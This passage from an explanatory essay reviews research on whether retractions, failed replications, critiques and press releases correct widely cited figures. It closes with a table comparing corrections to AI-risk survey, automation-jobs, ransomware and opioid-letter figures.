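Readers who saw an article may never see its retraction notice. *Media and social media attention to retracted articles according to Altmetric* compares the attention received by 3,097 retracted articles and their retraction notices. The two generally received similar amounts, usually very little. But among 168 articles that had been popular, 156 received more attention than their notices and only 12 received less. Part of that gap arises because these articles were selected for their popularity, so most things they could be compared with would be less popular. The comparison is still relevant to a famous figure,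 which has also already reached many people.

Some models of how scientists share information predict that news of a retraction spreads better when many people already know the finding. *Are Widely Known Findings Easier to Retract?* (2025) tests this prediction on real papers, and highly cited ones did lose more citations after retraction than obscure ones. A well-known claim may therefore be easier to correct among specialists, even if the notice never reaches members of the public who read about the claim once.

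### When a larger study contradicts the first

Most disputed findings stay in print, and they are usually challenged by a replication, in which other researchers repeat the study. *Citation Patterns Following a Strongly Contradictory Replication Result* (Hardwicke, Szűcs and colleagues, 2021) examines four psychology findings that were contradicted about as clearly as a finding can be. Two are "ego depletion", the idea that self-control runs down with use, and "facial feedback", the idea that making the face smile makes things seem funnier. The other two are claims that a glimpse of money or of the American flag shifts people's political views. For each finding, many laboratories together repeated the experiment with between 23 and 211 times as many participants as the original and found practically no effect.

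Hardwicke and colleagues read 604 articles that cited the original studies shortly before or after the replications and judged whether each one treated the finding as true.

The facial feedback replication seems to have had a modest effect. Favourable citations fell from 88 to 78 percent of the total, unfavourable ones rose from none to 7 percent, and citations per year dropped from 56 in 2015 to 41 in 2019. Citations to other articles from the same journal and year rose over the same period, so age alone doesn't explain the drop.

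Citations of the best-known ego depletion study hardly changed after it was replicated. The original study had 67 participants and the replication had 2,141. The share of citations that were favourable went from 79 percent before the replication to 77 percent afterwards, and the study received slightly more citations in 2019 than in 2015. Only about a fifth of the articles that cited it also mentioned the replication.

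Later articles that cited a less famous study of ego depletion, which had just 36 citations in all, were much more likely to cite the replication too. More than 88 percent did so, and the replication had used a version of that study's method. Authors who know of such an obscure study probably follow the subject closely. The famous study attracts passing mentions from people who don't, and a speech that quotes a risk figure is also mentioning it in passing.

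An author can reasonably still believe a finding after a failed replication, as long as they explain why. Sixty articles cited both the original study and its replication but still favored the original finding. About half of them gave a reason, usually that the replication had used a different method.

### How far do citations fall?

Four cases can't provide an average, and studies with larger samples disagree about whether failed replications reduce citations at all.

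Two studies use a project that repeated 100 psychology experiments and published the results in 2015. *The Effect of Replications on Citation Patterns* (Schafmeister, 2021) examined 95 of the replications and found little evidence that the results changed how often the original studies were cited. *Is Psychological Science Self-Correcting?* (Von Hippel, 2022) examined 98 of the original articles. Those that failed to replicate lost 5 to 9 percent of their citations relative to those that succeeded, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Fewer than 3 percent of the articles citing an original study also cited the replication.

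In economics, Coupé and Reed started with 204 replicated studies, 111 of which had failed to replicate. They matched replicated studies with others that had received nearly the same number of citations in each year up to the replication. They found no evidence that a failed replication reduced a study's citations.

*Nonreplicable publications are cited more than replicable ones* (Serra-Garcia and Gneezy, 2021) covers 80 papers from psychology, economics and the journals *Nature* and *Science*. The papers that failed to replicate received about 16 more citations a year than those that replicated. The gap was about as wide after the replications as before, and only 12 percent of later citations to the failed papers acknowledged the failure.

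The statement that papers which replicate "are cited 153 times less" could easily give rise to a false figure. It means 153 fewer citations per paper, but a reader could take it for a ratio and report that false findings are cited 153 times as often as true ones.

There are also reasons to doubt the gap itself. Schafmeister and another team both used only the psychology project and found no difference in citations between papers that replicated and papers that didn't. Serra-Garcia and Gneezy acknowledge that an earlier analysis, which pooled more replication projects without adjusting for anything else, found a slight relationship in the opposite direction. The gap was widest for papers in *Nature* and *Science*, but those replications came out in 2018, so the data include only one full year of later citations for them and would not show a correction that took several years to affect citations.

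The time elapsed since a correction could explain why some of these results differ. In *Failing to replicate predicts citation declines in psychology*, Clark, Connor and Isch (2023) compared citations to each of 228 papers before and after a failed replication. They estimate an average decline of 14 percent and found that the loss grew from year to year. The average appears to cover the whole 14 years after a paper's publication, including the years before anyone tried to replicate it. Based on the coefficients of their main model, citations would be almost half below the expected level five years after the failed replication, although in one of their alternative models the loss is about a fifth.

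This approach lacks a comparison group. Psychologists became warier of small, surprising experiments during the same decade, so citations to such papers might have fallen even without the replications. But some of the remaining citations are critical, so approving citations may have fallen faster than the total.

These studies are more compatible than their titles suggest. Von Hippel's estimated effect of 5 to 9 percent was too small to distinguish from zero in 98 articles, which isn't evidence that the true effect is zero. A small effect that builds up over time fits most of the evidence from psychology, though not the result from economics. Even if the larger estimates are right, a discredited finding would stay in use for many years. The estimate that 9 percent of jobs are at risk was a weaker challenge to the 47 percent estimate than these replications were to their originals, because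 it used a different method rather than a bigger sample.

### Reaching authors before they publish

If authors leave out a replication because they don't know about it, better tools could help. *Did you know this study was replicated?*, by Weinerova, Wallrich and Röseler, describes a library of more than 2,100 pairs of original studies and replications. They also helped build an add-on for Zotero, a reference manager, that shows the replication beside the original.

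A new trial uses the same library. According to its protocol, *FLoRA-Notify*, the organisers will email researchers whose preprints cite a replicated study, then check whether they add the replication or drop the original. Unlike the scientists in the retraction trial, these researchers can still change the text that contains the citation. The trial has no results yet, but others could easily copy the approach for a risk figure by sending a correction to people who write briefings before a debate.

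### Has preregistration been shown to matter?

The replications that Hardwicke and colleagues studied were all preregistered, and most later authors still ignored them. There was no comparable group of replications without preregistration, so it is unknown whether preregistration made later authors less likely to ignore a replication.

Research on preregistration mostly examines whether it makes findings more reliable, not whether it slows the spread of a figure. A prominent paper by Protzko and colleagues claimed that preregistration and other careful practices do improve reliability, because 16 findings from laboratories that used them held up unusually well in replications. *of course its preregistered just give me a sec* (2023), a post on a statistics blog, sets out objections by Bak-Coleman and Devezer. They pointed out that the team had counted any significant result in the expected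 direction as a success, had included laboratories' replications of their own work, and had counted several replications of the same finding. The post raises the possibility that the team chose this definition after seeing the data, which preregistration should rule out. The journal retracted the paper in 2024.

Preregistration may still be useful, but it only helps readers who look at the study, and people who copy a number from a newspaper don't look at it.

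### Critics cited as supporters

A published criticism can even be cited in support of the claim it attacks. In *Affirmative citation bias in scientific myth debunking*, Letrud and Hernes (2019) tracked citations of three articles that argue against the Hawthorne effect, the idea that people change their behaviour when they know someone is observing them.

Letrud and Hernes read 613 articles that cited at least one of the three critiques. The authors treated the effect as real in 468 of them, rejected it in 40, and were neutral in 105. In 404 of the 468, they cited the critique as if it supported the effect instead of arguing against it, which Greenberg would call citation diversion.

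Authors who affirmed the effect cited all three critiques as support for it, but at different rates. Of those who cited a 1978 reanalysis of the factory data, 96 percent used it as support, as did 92 percent of those who cited a 2000 article titled "The 'Hawthorne effect' – what did the original Hawthorne studies actually show?" The share was 58 percent for a 1992 article called "Was There a Hawthorne Effect?", the only one of the three with a title that openly casts doubt on the effect. Three articles are too few to prove that titles matter, but people also seem to have relied on the title of the opioid letter. So Sundin was wise to put his conclusion in the headline of his fact check, even if he overstated it.

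Letrud and Hernes suggest that the critiques may have helped to spread the myth. They can't establish this from their data, because the researchers who cited the critiques might have affirmed the effect just as often with some other reference. Their count also misses researchers who were convinced by the critiques, since they will usually stop mentioning the Hawthorne effect and so won't cite the critiques either. Hansard would likewise contain no record of a speechwriter who read Sundin's fact check and dropped the 10 percent figure.

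### Who admits the mistake, and where

Experiments can get at belief directly, which citation counts can't. Eriksson and Simpson (2013), in *Editorial Decisions May Perpetuate Belief in Invalid Research Findings*, asked 96 Americans to imagine that they had shared a remarkable finding and then came across a report that contradicted it. The participants rated the chance that the original finding was correct under four conditions:

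| | Original researchers don't respond | Original researchers accept the correction |
|---|---|---|
| Correction in a low-ranked online journal | 79% | 42% |
| Correction in the same prestigious journal | 50% | 16% |

A second experiment, which removed the references to prestige, produced a similar pattern. In that experiment, an admission by the original researchers reduced belief more than publication in the same journal did. In a third experiment, 73 people with at least a master's degree in a social science read about a real finding and a real correction. Belief fell by 21 percentage points among those told that the correction was in the same journal, and by 9 points among those told that it was in a lesser one. Learning how the two studies had been done then lowered belief further, by about the same amount in both groups.

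Everyone in these experiments learned of the correction, whereas outside experiments, corrections most often fail because people never learn of them. Two of the three experiments also used imaginary findings. They are therefore better evidence about what form a correction should take than about how much it will help. By their standard, the Forecasting Research Institute did well when it reworded its 23 percent figure, because the original authors made the change in the original document. Frey and Osborne published their clarification in a separate article and told readers that the public had misunderstood them, not that they had made a mistake.

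### Preventing the error in the press release

Preventing an error may be easier than correcting it after it has spread. In *The association between exaggeration in health related science news and academic press releases*, Sumner, Vivian-Griffiths and colleagues (2014) compared 462 press releases from leading British universities with the research papers behind them and with 668 news stories. They counted a claim as exaggerated if it went further than the paper. For example, a press release might say that wine causes a disease when the paper found only that people who drink more wine have higher rates of it.

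A third of the press releases about findings of this kind overstated causation. Of the news stories based on those releases, 81 percent did the same, compared with 18 percent of stories based on the other releases. The results were similar for exaggerated advice to readers (58 percent against 17) and for animal studies presented as if they applied to humans (86 percent against 10).

Sumner and colleagues also express the result for causal claims as an odds ratio of 20, which is easy to misquote. The odds of exaggeration were 81 to 19 (about 4.3) in one group and 18 to 82 (about 0.22) in the other, and the first is about 20 times the second. But 81 percent is only four and a half times 18 percent, so a reporter who wrote that exaggeration was "20 times as likely" would be wrong.

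The comparison doesn't prove that press releases cause the exaggeration, because the press officer and the reporter might each exaggerate an exciting study independently. But many reporters work from the press release under time pressure, so copying probably explains much of the exaggeration.

Universities seem to gain little from exaggerating. Among press releases about possible causes, 57 percent of the exaggerated ones led to at least one news story, compared with 50 percent of the others, a difference that could be chance. Press releases with a caveat about cause did better, if anything, than those without one. Bratton, Adams and colleagues (2020) report in *Causal overstatements reduced in press releases following academic study of health news* that overstated causal claims became less common in press releases after the 2014 study. The study may have embarrassed press officers into being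 more careful, though the timing alone can't show that.

A careful press release won't help if reporters have another source, such as the speech from which newspapers took Haldane's figure of 15 million jobs. MIT Sloan could have prevented much of the coverage of the 80 percent ransomware figure by leaving it out of its headline.

### The corrections side by side

None of the corrections to the risk figures had a comparison group, so nobody can measure their effects the way researchers have measured the effects of retractions. In the table, "examples" means that somebody is known to have used the figure after the correction, and "count" means that researchers or a database counted its uses.

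| Figure and practice | Who made the correction, and how soon | Where it appeared | Later use |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI survey, 10 percent: fact check | Sundin, nine months after the results | A news website | Examples: a campaign website and a Lords speech still used the 2022 survey |
| AI survey: repeated survey, with preregistration | AI Impacts, 17 months | A new paper | Examples: headlines moved to 5 percent in January 2024, but some campaigners kept the 2022 results |
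| AI survey: open code | AI Impacts, 11 months after the 2023 results | Its own website | Unknown; the new analysis covered dates, not risk |
| AI survey: FAQ | AI Impacts, over three years after the 2022 results | Its own website | Examples: the Lords speech came three months later |
| AI panel, 23 percent: new wording | Forecasting Research Institute, within seven weeks | The original paper and announcement | Examples: one blogger quoted the new wording; the old reading survives elsewhere |
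| Jobs, 47 percent: rival estimate | Arntz and colleagues, under three years | A separate working paper | Count: 7,625 citations of the journal version by August 2020, with critics and supporters mixed |
| Jobs: clarification | Osborne and Frey, four and a half years | A separate article | Examples: their own institution called it a prediction again in 2019 |
| Ransomware, 80 percent: withdrawal | MIT Sloan, seven months after the paper's date and two after the first news stories | Its own website | Examples: one article still had the figure in July 2026; others repeated it along with the criticism |
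| Opioid letter: journal's warning | *New England Journal of Medicine*, 37 years | Directly above the letter | Count up to 2017 only: approving citations were already falling before the warning |
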